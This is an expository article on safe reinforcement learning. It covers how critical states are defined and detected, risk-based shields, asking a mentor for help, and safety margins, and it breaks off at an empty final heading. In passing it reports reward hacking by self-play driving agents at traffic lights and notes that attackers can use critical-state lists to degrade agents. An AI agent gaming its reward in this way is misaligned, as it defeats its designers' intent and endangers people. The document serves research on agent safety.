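# Safe Reinforcement Learning and Knowing Which States Matter Before Deployment

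## Critical states and the argument that knowing them makes an agent safer

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. Engineers use it to train programs that play games, control robots and drive cars, and to tune language models. Safe reinforcement learning deals with agents whose mistakes can hurt someone or break something. Some of this research starts from the observation that an agent's next action hardly matters in most situations but decides the outcome in a few, which researchers call critical states. If developers could list these states before deploying an agent and check what it does in each, the agent should be safer. That conclusion depends on several separate claims, any of which could be false.

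### A motorway drive in the terms of reinforcement learning

A neural network that steers a car down a motorway receives the *state*, a description of the car's situation, several times a second. In *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018) trained agents in a simple driving simulator where the state held the car's lane, position and heading, plus the relative position, heading and speed of nearby cars. For each state, the network outputs an *action*. In their simulator the only action was a change of steering angle; a fuller version would also include braking and accelerating. After one time step, the agent receives a *reward*, a number that the designers assign to what just happened. Huang and colleagues rewarded forward progress and penalised getting close to other cars, leaving the centre of the lane and steering sharply.

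An agent's *policy* is the rule it uses to choose actions in each state. *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) defines it as a probability distribution over the available actions in every state, so a policy might brake with probability 0.9 and change lanes with probability 0.1. Training adjusts the policy until it collects a high *return*, the total reward from a given moment on. Later rewards usually count for less because each step of delay multiplies them by a discount factor slightly below 1. With a factor of 0.99, a point earned a hundred steps from now adds only about 0.37 to the return.

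The *Q-value* of an action is the return the agent can expect if it takes that action now and follows its policy afterwards. Suppose the car earns 1 point for each step of progress and loses 500 points in a crash, which ends the drive. On an open road, holding speed is worth about 100 points (the sum of 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² and so on), and easing off slightly is worth perhaps 99. If the car in front brakes hard, braking as well is worth, say, 95, while holding speed and crashing two steps later is worth 1 + 0.99 − 490, or about −488. The agent has to learn estimates of these values from experience, and the estimates can be badly wrong in states it has seldom visited.

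Most of that experience comes from a *simulator*, a program that takes the current state and the agent's action and computes the next state and the reward. According to *TerraZero* (2026), reinforcement learning for driving has advanced as simulators have become faster, often through self-play. In self-play, the agent trains in traffic made up of copies of itself, so the traffic gets harder as the agent improves. Developers also use simulators to look for problems before anyone gets hurt. The Decoder's *Waymo taps Google Deepmind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios* reports that the robotaxi company Waymo had driven nearly 200 million autonomous miles on real roads by early 2026, and billions in simulation. Its engineers can replay a scene with a different driving action, or create one that no Waymo car has encountered, such as an elephant in the road.

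### Safety while learning and safety in service

*A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2015) defines the field as learning policies with a high expected return in problems where reasonable performance or safety constraints also matter, "during the learning and/or deployment processes". Safety during learning and safety during deployment are rather different problems.

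An agent that learns by trial has to try some bad actions, and one bad trial can destroy a real helicopter. In *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning*, García and Fernández aim to limit the damage with an algorithm that starts from mediocre but robust behaviour and improves it cautiously, on tasks that include parking a car and hovering a helicopter. For an agent trained in a simulator, where crashes do no damage, the hard part comes after training, when somebody has to decide whether the finished policy may go on the road and under what supervision. Finding critical states before deployment is meant to help with that decision.

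Average scores can show that an agent has a problem without showing what the problem is. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) trained driving policies by self-play on the map of a real city where they eventually want to use them. The policies scored lower than an earlier system on standard benchmarks. Looking at particular situations showed that part of the gap came from reward hacking at traffic lights, where the agent collected reward in a way its designers did not intend, and part from the lack of any incentive to stop at stop signs.

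### Where the choice matters

The standard example is the video game Pong, in which a paddle has to hit a ball back. A wrong move matters little while the ball is far away, because there is plenty of time to correct it, but it loses the point when the ball has almost reached the paddle. Grushin, Woods and colleagues (2024) explain criticality this way in *Criticality and Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning*, and Huang and colleagues used Pong with human participants. *Criticality-Based Varying Step-Number Algorithm for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) suggests a measure that rises steadily as the ball approaches. Criticality is then a matter of degree, so anyone listing "the critical states" has to choose a cut-off.

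In Huang and colleagues' motorway example, a car with no vehicles nearby can hold its speed, slow down a little or turn slightly without changing how the drive ends. If the vehicle directly in front slams on its brakes, the car must slow down at once. In the invented numbers above, the options differ by 1 point on the open road and by 583 points behind the braking car. Most formulas for criticality measure some version of this difference.

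A state can be dangerous without being critical. *Adaptive Failure Search Using Critical States from Domain Experts* (2023) points out that when a collision is imminent, all actions may have similar Q-values because none of them changes the outcome much. The critical state came a second or two earlier, when the choice of action still mattered. A detector that relies on the spread of Q-values can therefore be working correctly even if it flags nothing just before impact.

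The spread also depends on which actions count as options. Spielberg and Azaria (2018), in *The Concept of Criticality in Reinforcement Learning*, consider a car on a straight road with no traffic. A driver who suddenly wrenches the wheel will hit a wall, even though the car doesn't seem to be in a critical state. Huang's empty motorway avoids this problem only because the alternative actions there are slight. Spielberg and Azaria suggest giving more weight to plausible actions. Without some limit of this kind, every second of motorway driving would count as critical, and a list of critical states would be useless.

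### Critical according to the agent and critical in the world

The quickest way to find the states that are critical according to the agent is to read its Q-values or action probabilities. Huang and colleagues distinguish these from the states a human expert would pick, and they want users to notice where the two sets differ. Suppose a self-driving policy treats stopping as critical at a red light, at a crosswalk with a pedestrian on it, and at an empty crosswalk. The empty crosswalk clearly doesn't belong in the set, and a passenger might refuse the ride because of it. Another passenger might accept the ride but notice that the set doesn't include pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, and be ready to take control in that situation.

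That missing pedestrian is a false negative, a critical state that the method does not flag, and false negatives are the harder kind of error to catch. For example, a policy with no incentive to stop at stop signs would earn much the same return from stopping as from rolling through when no other car is in sight. Its Q-values for the two actions would be close together, so a method based on Q-values would not flag the junction. The missing incentive would explain both why the agent doesn't know the junction is critical and why the junction isn't on the list.

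Grushin and colleagues considered defining criticality by comparing actions under the best possible policy, which would make it depend on the environment alone. They rejected this as impractical because finding such a policy can be intractable. They instead measure how much return the agent loses when random actions replace its choices for a while. They acknowledge that this measure is low where the agent's own choice is the mistake, because random actions then lose little return. *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2024) treats a traffic state as critical when the estimated chance of a crash from it is above zero. This definition depends more on the road than on the agent's judgment of it, but it measures danger rather than how much the choice of action matters. *Critical-State RL* (2026), which studies language-model agents, defines a state as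 critical only relative to a given policy and a reference policy.

The agent's own list is good evidence of what the agent has learned. It is much weaker evidence of where the agent will fail.

### Explaining moments and explaining inputs

Methods that find critical states belong to explainable reinforcement learning, which tries to make trained agents understandable to people. *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Cheng, Yu and Xing, 2025) distinguishes feature-level explanations, which identify the parts of the input that most influence an action, from state-level explanations, which identify the steps that most affect the result. It also describes methods that trace behaviour back to training data, and policies that people can read directly. The best-known feature-level tool is the saliency map, a heat map laid over the input. For the braking car, it might highlight the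 tail lights of the vehicle in front. A state-level method would identify the moment in a forty-minute drive when braking mattered.

Gozlan and Goldman (2026) object in *SPOTting the Future* that feature-level methods stay within a single time step, so they cannot show how a decision plays out later. A state-level method can find the right second but leave open whether the car braked for the tail lights or for the shadow of a bridge. Grushin and colleagues suggest first using criticality to cut an episode of thousands or millions of steps down to a few moments, then using another technique to examine those moments.

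People also need context to judge a state. The HIGHLIGHTS algorithm, described in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2025), selects important states by their Q-values and shows each one in a short sequence with the steps before and after it.

### What people would do with the list

The most direct use of critical states is to let a reviewer refuse to deploy an agent that takes a wrong action in one of them or treats an absurd state as critical. Huang and colleagues contrast this with the usual assurance that a car has driven a million miles without an accident, which leaves a passenger not knowing what the car still cannot handle.

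Testers can use the list to decide which states to test. *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (2022) points out that safety-critical events are so rare that most driving data contain little information about them. If a critical state occurs on average once in 10,000 steps, independently at each step, about 37% of 10,000-step test drives will not contain it. *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation* addresses this by removing uncritical states from simulated sequences and joining the critical ones, so that learning concentrates on the steps that can lead to a crash.

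Developers can also reset the simulator to a critical state and resume training the agent from there. Cheng and colleagues warn that this easily leads to overfitting, in which the agent performs well in the chosen states at the expense of others. A later method mixes critical starting points with ordinary ones to avoid this.

The remaining use of critical states is to help a person decide, after deployment, when to watch the agent and when to take over. Grushin and colleagues imagine one team overseeing several drones or self-driving trucks and turning to whichever is in a critical state. In the traffic-signal system that Gozlan and Goldman study, the agent only recommends actions, which a human operator follows or overrides.

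An attacker can also use the list of critical states. Cheng and colleagues describe experiments in which interfering at just 10% of time steps substantially reduced an agent's reward, and more accurate explanations made the attacks more effective.

### The argument in four premises

Put in order, the case for finding critical states before deployment runs like this:

1. A small share of states accounts for most of the serious harm.
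2. A method can find those states.
3. People or automated tests can judge whether the agent behaves well in them.
4. Acting on that judgement lowers the risk.

The argument's premises have a multiplicative effect. Suppose, for illustration, that 80% of the harm arises in critical states, the method finds 80% of that harm, reviewers recognise 80% of what the method finds, and the remedy works 80% of the time. The whole procedure then removes about 41% of the harm, before subtracting any harm the remedy causes, for instance if a supervisor stops paying attention whenever no state is flagged. Strong evidence for one premise therefore cannot replace evidence for another.

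Evidence on the first premise comes from simulation, hospital records and logs of language-model agents, and it varies a lot by task. In *Ranking Policy Decisions*, Pouget, Chockler and colleagues (2020) ranked the states of trained game-playing agents by importance. They let each agent choose its own action only in the top-ranked states and had it repeat its previous action everywhere else. To recover 90% of the original score, the agent needed its own choices in 10% of states in Breakout, 21% in Pong and 95% in Riverraid. A small share of states can still account for most of the steps in a game. In DemonAttack, 20% of states were enough, but the agent was following its own policy on 98% of steps. These results measure game scores, and harm may be distributed differently.

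The second premise needs formal analysis of what a definition guarantees, simulations that measure the consequences of mistakes, and tests of whether explanations match the agent's real behaviour. Grushin and colleagues complain that earlier measures came without error rates and that evaluations of them tended to ignore false negatives. Their own results with the shooting game Beamrider illustrate the difficulty. Just before the agent was destroyed, a quick estimate of criticality was in the top 5% of its values in 47% of cases for one agent and 22% for another. This is far better than chance, but it misses more than half of the losses. Researchers also disagree about which signal marks a critical state. Huang and colleagues offer low randomness in the agent's choice as one mark, while *CARL* (2025) finds that high randomness marks critical states for language-model agents. Saulières counts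 eight works that summarise a policy by its critical states, and their definitions of these states vary.

The natural evidence for the third premise comes from experiments with people, such as the Berkeley user studies by Huang and colleagues, and from automated failure searches. One reason to doubt the premise is that two agents of very different ability may act alike in the states that matter most. *I Don't Think So* (2021) observes that summaries of those states would then make the agents look equally good. Pouget and colleagues found something similar in CartPole, a task of balancing a pole on a moving cart, where a good policy and a bad one agreed on 80% of actions in the most important 10% of states. Their explanation is that policies learn the right actions in the most important states first. If the same holds beyond CartPole, reviewers who looked only at the highest-ranked states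 could approve both policies.

The fourth premise requires before-and-after comparisons: retraining experiments, failure searches that lead to repairs, trials of human supervision, and safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Grushin and colleagues left a study of their method with human operating teams to future work. Uses that rely on a person taking over also face a timing problem. Huang and colleagues note that a passenger who discovers only in the critical state that the car cannot handle it may be too late to recover. The warning therefore has to come before the car reaches that state.

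## Formal definitions of a critical state and what they guarantee

Researchers have defined critical states with several formulas. Some use the agent's outputs, measuring either how random its choice of action is or how far apart its Q-values are. Others ignore the agent and use a model of the environment to calculate how likely each action is to end in an accident. These formulas are all static, meaning they score one state at a time, whereas true criticality uses simulation to measure how much reward the agent loses after a series of random actions. The formulas can disagree about the same state, and each fails for different reasons.

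### Randomness in the agent's choice

Entropy measures how evenly a policy spreads its probability over the available actions. If π(a|s) is the probability of action a in state s, the entropy is

H(s) = −Σ π(a|s) ln π(a|s), summed over the actions.

With three actions, the policy's entropy H(s) ranges from 0, when one action is certain, to 1.10, when all three are equally likely. Huang and colleagues call a state critical if H(s) is below a threshold t, reasoning that an agent should strongly favor some actions over others only where the choice matters.

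Ordinary training maximizes only return, and many of the resulting policies choose one action with near certainty everywhere, on the open road as well as behind a braking car. Every state then counts as critical. Huang and colleagues therefore used maximum-entropy training, which adds an entropy bonus of α × H(s) to the reward at each step, where α sets the bonus's weight. The agent learns to act more randomly on the open road, where doing so barely reduces return, but not behind the braking car, where the bonus is too small to offset the risk of a crash.

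Even with this training, they found Q-values more reliable, because a policy can earn the bonus by exploiting quirks of the simulator. One quirk they mention is action clipping, which reduces any command beyond a limit to that limit. If the wheels turn no further than 30 degrees, an agent can choose at random between commands of 40, 60 and 90 degrees, which gives its policy high entropy, and still make the same hard turn every time.

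*DiVeR* (2026), a method for robots, does the opposite and treats high variation among possible actions as a sign that the choice matters, as *CARL* does for language-model agents. It samples several candidate actions from a trained policy and measures how much their internal representations vary. The candidates stay close together while the arm moves through free space and scatter just before it grasps an object. The difference probably comes from training. An entropy bonus teaches an agent to act randomly where doing so barely reduces its reward. Without the bonus, a wide spread more likely means that several ways of continuing look plausible and some of them are wrong. Anyone who applies an entropy threshold without knowing how the policy was trained could therefore rank the states in reverse.

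### Gaps and variances in Q-values

Huang and colleagues' other definition uses the value gap. A state is critical if

max Q(s,a) − average Q(s,a) > t,

where both the maximum and the average run over all actions. For a continuous action such as steering, the range first has to be cut into steps. The gap has a plain meaning. It is the return the agent can expect to lose if one uniformly random action replaces its best action and it follows its policy from then on.

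If the Q-values are correct, a small gap limits the damage a single mistake can do. The gap is the average loss across all actions, so the largest loss is at most the gap times the number of actions. With three actions and a gap of 2, no action loses more than 6. With 21 actions and the same gap, one could lose 42. If the Q-values are estimates that each lie within e of the truth, the gap can be off by up to 2e. For a neural network's Q-values, e is normally unknown, so the gap comes with no guarantee.

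Karino, Ohmura and Kuniyoshi (2020), in *Identifying Critical States by the Action-Based Variance of Expected Return*, start from how uncertain the return is. They take the variance of the return before the agent has chosen an action and subtract the average variance that remains once it has chosen. The variance that remains comes from chance and from the agent's later choices. By the law of total variance, the difference equals the variance of the Q-values across actions:

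importance(s) = Var[Q(s,a)], with every action weighted equally.

Luck drops out of this measure. If a coin toss decides the outcome whatever the agent does, the state scores zero.

In a maze of 121 cells with a column of cliffs down the middle and a single gap, the method gave its highest score to the cell in the gap. In the game Breakout, it flagged frames in which the paddle had to move towards the ball, but not a frame in which the paddle would hit the ball whatever the agent did.

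Karino and colleagues' threshold is less suited to safety work because it always marks the top 10% of states as critical. They wanted to speed up learning, and changing the share from 5% to 50% made no significant difference to their results, but the choice would matter a great deal to a reviewer. With a fixed share, a car driving around an empty car park would get as long a list of critical states as one in city traffic, so the length of the list would not show how dangerous the task is.

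### Which actions count as options

The objection in *The Concept of Criticality in Reinforcement Learning* about wrenching the wheel on an empty road applies to every formula that compares actions. Spielberg and Azaria partly answer it themselves in *Criticality-Based Varying Step-Number Algorithm for Reinforcement Learning*, where they argue that the variance may still be low because most actions on such a road, like changing speed or steering modestly, have no meaningful effect.

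Whether that answer works depends on which actions the designer lists. Suppose the car has 21 steering angles, of which 19 are worth 100 points and the two most extreme are worth −400. The value gap between the best action and the average is about 48. Adding 180 harmless options, such as small changes of speed, cuts the gap to about 5, although the road is the same and the car can still hit the wall. The difference between the best action and the worst is 500 in both cases.

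Spielberg and Azaria's later paper also formalizes their earlier remedy by weighting each action by the probability that the agent takes it. Criticality then depends on the policy as well as the state. In their example, a chance at a three-point shot is less critical for a novice basketball player than for a professional, because the novice will probably miss anyway.

The weighting removes the wild swerve, but it also hides emergencies that the agent handles well. Take a state with Q-values of 10, −90 and −90. The plain variance is about 2,222. If the policy picks the good action 98% of the time, the weighted variance is 196, and if it always picks the good action, the weighted variance is zero. If an agent reliably brakes for pedestrians, its list of critical states would leave out the states where it does so. That may be acceptable for speeding up learning, which is what Spielberg and Azaria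 use criticality for, but it is bad for safety reviewers, who want to see those states.

### Four states compared

An example with invented numbers shows how differently the definitions can classify the same states. A car can take three actions in each of four states. In A, the road is open. In B, the vehicle in front brakes hard and only one action avoids a crash. In C, a crash is almost certain whatever the car does. In D, an exit is coming up, and missing it means a long detour but no danger.

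The last two columns use risk, the probability that an action leads to a breach of a safety rule (here, a crash) even if the safest possible actions follow it. A risk above 0.05 counts as too high. The entropy column is calculated for a maximum-entropy agent with α = 10 that has fully learned its task, so it picks each action with probability proportional to e^(Q/α).

| State | Q-values | Value gap | Variance | Entropy | Risks | Category by risk |
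|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, open road | 10, 9, 9 | 0.67 | 0.22 | 1.10 | 0, 0, 0 | safe |
| B, braking vehicle | 10, −90, −90 | 66.67 | 2,222 | 0.00 | 0, 1, 1 | critical |
| C, crash almost certain | −90, −95, −95 | 3.33 | 5.56 | 1.07 | 0.9, 0.95, 0.95 | dangerous |
| D, motorway exit | 10, −40, −40 | 33.33 | 556 | 0.08 | 0, 0, 0 | safe |

With a threshold of 20, the value gap flags B and the harmless exit, D, but not C, where a crash is at least 90% likely. Raising the threshold to 50 removes D, but only because the penalty for a missed exit is 50 points in this example. With a penalty of 100 points, D would have the same Q-values as B. No threshold flags C without also flagging D. Variance ranks the four states in the same order as the value gap. So does entropy at α = 10, but at α = 1 the entropy in C drops to 0.08 and C looks critical.

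State C does not meet the value-gap criterion for a critical state, but a reviewer would still want to know that the agent can reach C.

Now suppose the agent rarely met state B in training and wrongly estimates its Q-values as 10, 9 and 9. The value gap drops from 66.67 to 0.67, and the gap, variance and entropy all match those of state A, the open road. B is now a false negative, and no threshold can flag it without also flagging A. The error would also change behaviour, because the maximum-entropy agent in the table would now pick one of the two fatal actions about 64% of the time.

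### Calculating risk from a model of the world

A calculation that never uses the agent's estimates avoids this error. *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) starts from a world model and a safety rule, both of which people have to supply. The world model is a Markov decision process, which lists the states, the actions available in each, and the probability of every next state after each action. The safety rule is written in formal logic and might say, for example, that the agent must not reach an unsafe position within 30 steps.

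The calculation works backwards. With no steps left, the risk of a state is 1 if it breaks the rule and 0 otherwise. With h steps left, the risk of an action is the average risk of the states it can lead to:

risk(s,a,h) = Σ P(s'|s,a) × risk(s', h−1), summed over the next states s'.

A state's risk is the risk of its safest action. If holding speed leads to a state with risk 0.02 with probability 0.9, and to a state with risk 0.5 with probability 0.1, then the risk of holding speed is 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.068. Existing model-checking software repeats this calculation until it has computed the risk of every state and action.

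Rieder and colleagues then choose a risk threshold ε and sort the states into four categories. A state is safe if every action has a risk of at most ε, and critical if some actions stay within ε and others exceed it. It is dangerous if every action exceeds ε but the agent has not yet broken the safety rule, and unsafe if the agent has already broken it. Dangerous states resemble the medical dead ends that other researchers look for in hospital records. Separating them from critical states solves the problem with C, and the exit in D is no longer critical because a detour breaks no safety rule.

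Pranger, Chockler and colleagues (2024), in *Test Where Decisions Matter*, use the same kind of model to rank states for testing. For each action in a state, they compute the highest probability of staying safe after taking it. The state's score is the largest difference in that probability between any two actions. B scores 1, C scores 0.05, and A and D score 0. The algorithm also tracks the probability of staying safe itself, which is at most 0.1 in C. With a required safety level of, say, 0.95, it therefore puts C among the failure states despite its low score, before anyone tests the policy there.

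The algorithm also keeps a pessimistic estimate, which assumes that the policy takes the worst action in every untested state. If this estimate meets the required level for a state, the policy is provably safe from that state onwards in the given model, even if testers have checked only a small part of the policy. For very large problems, Pranger and colleagues group similar states and test a few from each group, which they acknowledge can miss unsafe behaviour.

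### A shield and three trees to explain it

Once every action has been assigned a risk, a shield is easy to build. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (2018) presents an early one for Markov decision processes. Rieder and colleagues' shield allows every action whose risk is at most ε. In a dangerous state no action qualifies, so the shield allows only the one with the lowest risk. In the example above, the car could take any action in A and D, but only one in each of B and C.

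The result is a large lookup table that gives no reasons. Rieder and colleagues add the reasons in the form of decision trees, which classify a state through a series of simple questions such as whether the distance is below 5 metres. They illustrate the three levels with an agent at position 3 that has an obstacle ahead at position 7:

1. The first tree gives the category of the state. This one is critical because the obstacle is between 3 and 10 metres away.
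2. The second tree gives the permitted actions. Only braking is safe because the distance is less than 5 metres.
3. The third tree shows what would follow from a forbidden action. If the agent keeps its speed it will be at position 5 one step later, and from there even braking ends in a collision within two steps.

The first tree is ready before deployment, and the other two are used to answer questions while the agent runs. The software builds the third by collecting the most probable routes from the forbidden action to an accident until their combined probability exceeds ε.

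Rieder and colleagues tested this on Frozen Lake, a grid of slippery tiles with holes in it, where each move has a 5% chance of going in the wrong direction. They set ε at 0.075. In one position the shield blocks a move north because, as the third tree shows, routes into a hole have a combined probability of 0.08. Across random grids from 5 × 5 to 50 × 50, the trees were several orders of magnitude smaller than the lookup tables. The trees grew when holes covered 20% of the grid, because many holes close together make critical and dangerous states harder to tell apart. Over five training runs, shielded agents learned to reach the goal, while unshielded ones stayed in the safe area near the start.

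The hardest test was a three-lane highway on which the car could change speed. The shield had 232,216 entries and the first-level tree had 57 nodes, though an appendix puts the tree at slightly below 70. A single tree for the entire shield had 555 nodes, so most of the reduction comes from using a tree at all. Finding out which actions are permitted also requires reading a second-level tree, which averaged about 45 nodes. The small trees depend on people supplying helpful quantities, such as the distance to the nearest hole or the room left for braking.

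The first-level tree reproduces the shield's categories without error, but it doesn't explain why the neural network chooses one permitted action over another. Rieder and colleagues measured how explainable a tree is by counting its nodes and left a user study to future work, so it is still an open question whether people can use the trees.

The safety guarantee is only as reliable as the world model. Rieder and colleagues set ε to zero on the highway, so the shield should have ruled out every collision. The shielded car still crashed a few times while training on the three-lane road, because the model didn't match the simulator exactly. A real motorway will break a zero-risk guarantee more easily than this simple simulator did. The shield works even if the agent misjudges state B, but it too will miss B if the model wrongly assumes that the vehicle in front never brakes that hard.

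### How small permitted risks add up

Even with a perfect model, a shield with a threshold above zero doesn't keep the total probability of a crash below that threshold. The calculated risk of an action assumes that the agent takes the safest actions afterwards, but the shield doesn't force it to. For example, a state might have one harmless action and a shortcut that causes a crash 4% of the time and otherwise leads back to the same state. The shortcut's risk is 0.04, so a shield with ε = 0.05 allows it every time. An agent that keeps choosing the shortcut, up to 50 times, crashes with a probability of about 87%.

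*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) shows that standard probabilistic shields, which judge each step separately, do not guarantee that the total probability of an accident stays below a chosen limit, although people would naturally expect them to. Whether an action is acceptable can depend on how much risk the agent has already taken. When the safety target is a limit on total risk, criticality therefore depends on more than the current state, and a fixed list of critical states cannot be complete.

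They also prove that no shield can always keep total risk within the limit without interfering with any safe policy. In their counterexample, a chance event sends the agent to one of two states with equal probability, and each state has one harmless action and one that certainly leads to disaster. The limit on total risk is 0.5, so a policy that takes the bad action in only one state meets the limit exactly, while a policy that takes it in both always ends in disaster. When the agent reaches one state and chooses the bad action, the shield has no information about what the agent would have done in the other. If the shield allows the bad action in both states, it isn't safe, and if it blocks the action in either, it interferes with a policy that was within the limit.

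Heck and colleagues offer several compromises. A pessimistic shield assumes the worst about everything it can't observe, and in their experiments it permitted no more than a shield that allows no risk. An optimistic shield assumes the best and blocked only a few clearly dangerous actions. A third kind starts strict and becomes more permissive as it processes recorded or live behaviour, while keeping total risk below the limit throughout. It gave the best results, but it can need a very large number of recorded situations before it becomes permissive.

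### Asking for help when there is no model

Often nobody has a reliable world model, and the agent has to learn while it works. If mistakes are permanent, it cannot reliably succeed without further assumptions. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) illustrates this with a choice between two untried actions. One leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the agent cannot tell which is which without trying one. The paper's solution is to give the agent a mentor it can ask before it acts.

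Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, had analyzed the simpler case in which the agent's only goal is to avoid catastrophe. At each of T time steps, the agent either acts or asks the mentor, who shows it what to do. Each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, and the product of these probabilities is the agent's overall chance of avoiding it. Small risks compound, so an agent that is 99.9% safe at each step has a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 steps. Regret is the difference between the mentor's overall chance and the agent's. The mentor doesn't have to be perfect, but low regret only guarantees that the agent is nearly as safe as the mentor.

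The theory needs an assumption called local generalization. If the mentor showed the agent what to do in one situation, the extra risk of taking the same action in another must be at most proportional to the distance between the two situations.

This assumption alone isn't enough. The paper proves that if an agent asks the mentor about a shrinking share of its steps, its worst-case regret approaches 1, meaning it is almost certain to cause a catastrophe that the mentor would certainly have avoided. The proof divides the possible situations into many small sections, each with its own correct action, so the agent learns nothing about one section by asking about another. The agent cannot ask about them all and has to guess in the rest.

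The result changes if the mentor's policy belongs to a known family that is simple enough to learn in the ordinary setting, where mistakes can be repaired. For such families, Plaut and colleagues give an algorithm that follows a standard learning method by default but asks for help when the current situation is too far from every earlier one in which the mentor chose the action the agent now plans to take. As T grows, both the regret and the share of steps on which the agent asks for help go to zero. The total added risk can shrink over a longer run because the algorithm sets a stricter standard for what counts as familiar when the run is longer.

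The 2025 paper extends this to agents that must also earn reward in a world with inescapable states. Apart from constants and logarithms, its bounds on lost reward and on the number of questions both grow as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where T is the number of steps and n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. Over a million steps, this factor is about 32,000 for one dimension, or a question on 3% of steps. For ten dimensions it is about 530,000, or more than half of all steps, and halving that share would require running the agent about four million times as long. A driving scene has far more than ten dimensions. The theorem shows that safe learning with less and less help is possible in principle, but Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm isn't ready for practical use. They suggest that starting with recorded data could improve the bounds considerably.

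This approach identifies unfamiliar states instead of critical ones. An agent that misjudges state B would still ask for help there, whatever its Q-values, as long as B looked unlike anything it had asked about before. It would also waste questions on new but harmless states. The method requires a perfect measure of familiarity, and building one is an unsolved problem. The camera image behind a braking vehicle may differ from an ordinary one by little more than a pair of brake lights. If the two images are close under the agent's distance measure, local generalization fails and the agent drives on without asking.

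## Measuring criticality by simulating mistakes

Developers who don't trust an agent's Q-values can find out how harmful mistakes are by forcing the agent to make some. Grushin and colleagues do this in a simulator by making the agent take random actions. This is far too slow to do during deployment, so they do it beforehand and use the results to calibrate a quick estimate that the agent can compute as it runs. Grushin, Woods and colleagues (2023) first published a two-page summary of the method, *Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning*.

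### Replaying an episode with random actions

The *true criticality* of time step t, for n random actions, is

c(t, n) = E[R | the agent's policy] − E[R | n random actions, then the agent's policy],

where R is the discounted return from t onwards. The random actions come from a uniform draw over all available actions, including the one the agent would have chosen. With three actions, about a third of the "mistakes" are therefore not mistakes at all. If n is 1 and the agent always takes its best action, the formula gives the value gap, except that it uses simulated outcomes and not the agent's estimates. Larger values of n cover lapses that last longer than one step.

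An exact answer would require trying every possible sequence of actions. With nine actions and n = 16 there are about 1.9 quadrillion, so Grushin and colleagues take a sample:

1. Run the episode up to time t and save the simulator's state.
2. Let the agent continue with its own policy and record the return.
3. Go back to the saved state, take n random actions, hand control back to the agent and record the return.
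4. Repeat step 3 at least ten times, until the average is accurate to within about 0.2 with 95% confidence.
5. Subtract the average return in step 3 from the return in step 2.

Suppose the agent earns 10 points when left alone, and 10, 9, 10, 4 and 7 in five replays with four random actions each. The replays average 8, so the estimated true criticality for n = 4 is 2 points. (Five replays keep the arithmetic short; the real procedure would continue.)

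The simulator has to be able to return to an earlier state, either by loading a saved copy or, if it is deterministic, by replaying the same actions from the start. The method doesn't work in a random environment that nobody can reset, so it can't measure true criticality on a real road.

The 2023 paper uses random actions rather than the worst ones, which an adversary would pick, because the agent may misjudge its actions. The action it ranks lowest might be harmless, and the test would then underestimate the danger. Grushin and colleagues also considered using the variance of the return, but they show with an example of 21 actions that variance can be higher where a random action does less harm. If the agent's choice yields 100 points and the other 20 all yield −100, a random action lowers the return by about 190 points on average. If the rewards are instead spread evenly from −100 to 100,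 the average loss is only 100 points, yet the variance is twice as high.

### From a quick estimate to a safety margin

*Proxy criticality* is any quickly computed score that tends to rise with true criticality. Grushin and colleagues adapted theirs from earlier work on when to attack an agent. For agents trained with APE-X, an algorithm that learns Q-values, the proxy is the highest Q-value minus the lowest. Agents trained with A3C output action probabilities, so their proxy is the largest log probability minus the smallest. A supervisor can do little with a proxy value of 5 until someone has worked out how many points are at stake at that value.

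The team ran 1,000 episodes for each combination of game and agent and picked one moment from each episode. For every moment, they recorded the proxy value and the true criticality for n = 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32. They picked half of the moments at random and the other half to cover the whole range of proxy values, because high values are rare. The random half was meant to catch false negatives. Earlier evaluations, such as the one for EDGE, a method that learns which steps decided an episode, changed actions only at the steps with the highest scores, so they could not detect critical moments with low scores.

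The next step smooths the 1,000 tuples into a density plot for each n. For each proxy value p, the plot gives b(p, n), the 95th percentile of true criticality: 95% of moments with that proxy value should cost no more than this. Where a curve dips as the proxy rises, the software flattens the dip, which can only make the result more cautious. The *safety margin* for a tolerance ζ is then

s(p, ζ) = the largest tested n for which b(p, n′) ≤ ζ at every tested n′ up to n.

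If even one random action could exceed the tolerance, the margin is 0. Here is a lookup table with invented numbers:

| 95th percentile of loss | n = 1 | n = 2 | n = 4 | n = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy value 1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Proxy value 6 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 1.3 | 2.4 |

If the supervisor accepts a loss of 0.5 points, the agent can take four random actions at proxy value 1 but only one at proxy value 6. Accepting a loss of 1 point raises these margins to eight and two.

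*Combining AI control systems and human decision support via robustness and criticality* (Woods, Grushin and colleagues, 2024) derives margins in the same way for a different kind of agent, one that plans ahead with a learned model of the game. In a quiet moment of Beamrider with a proxy value of 2.95, four random actions stayed within a loss of 101 points. When an obstacle was approaching and the proxy value was 28.7, allowing four random actions required a loss tolerance of 326 points.

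The guarantee is weaker than it sounds because true criticality is an average over random action sequences, and the 95% refers to moments, not sequences. If one sequence in 81 loses 40 points at a given moment and the rest lose nothing, the average loss is 0.49, so the moment passes a tolerance of 0.5 despite the disastrous sequence. Someone who cares about rare catastrophes would also want a percentile over the sequences.

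### What happened in Pong and Beamrider

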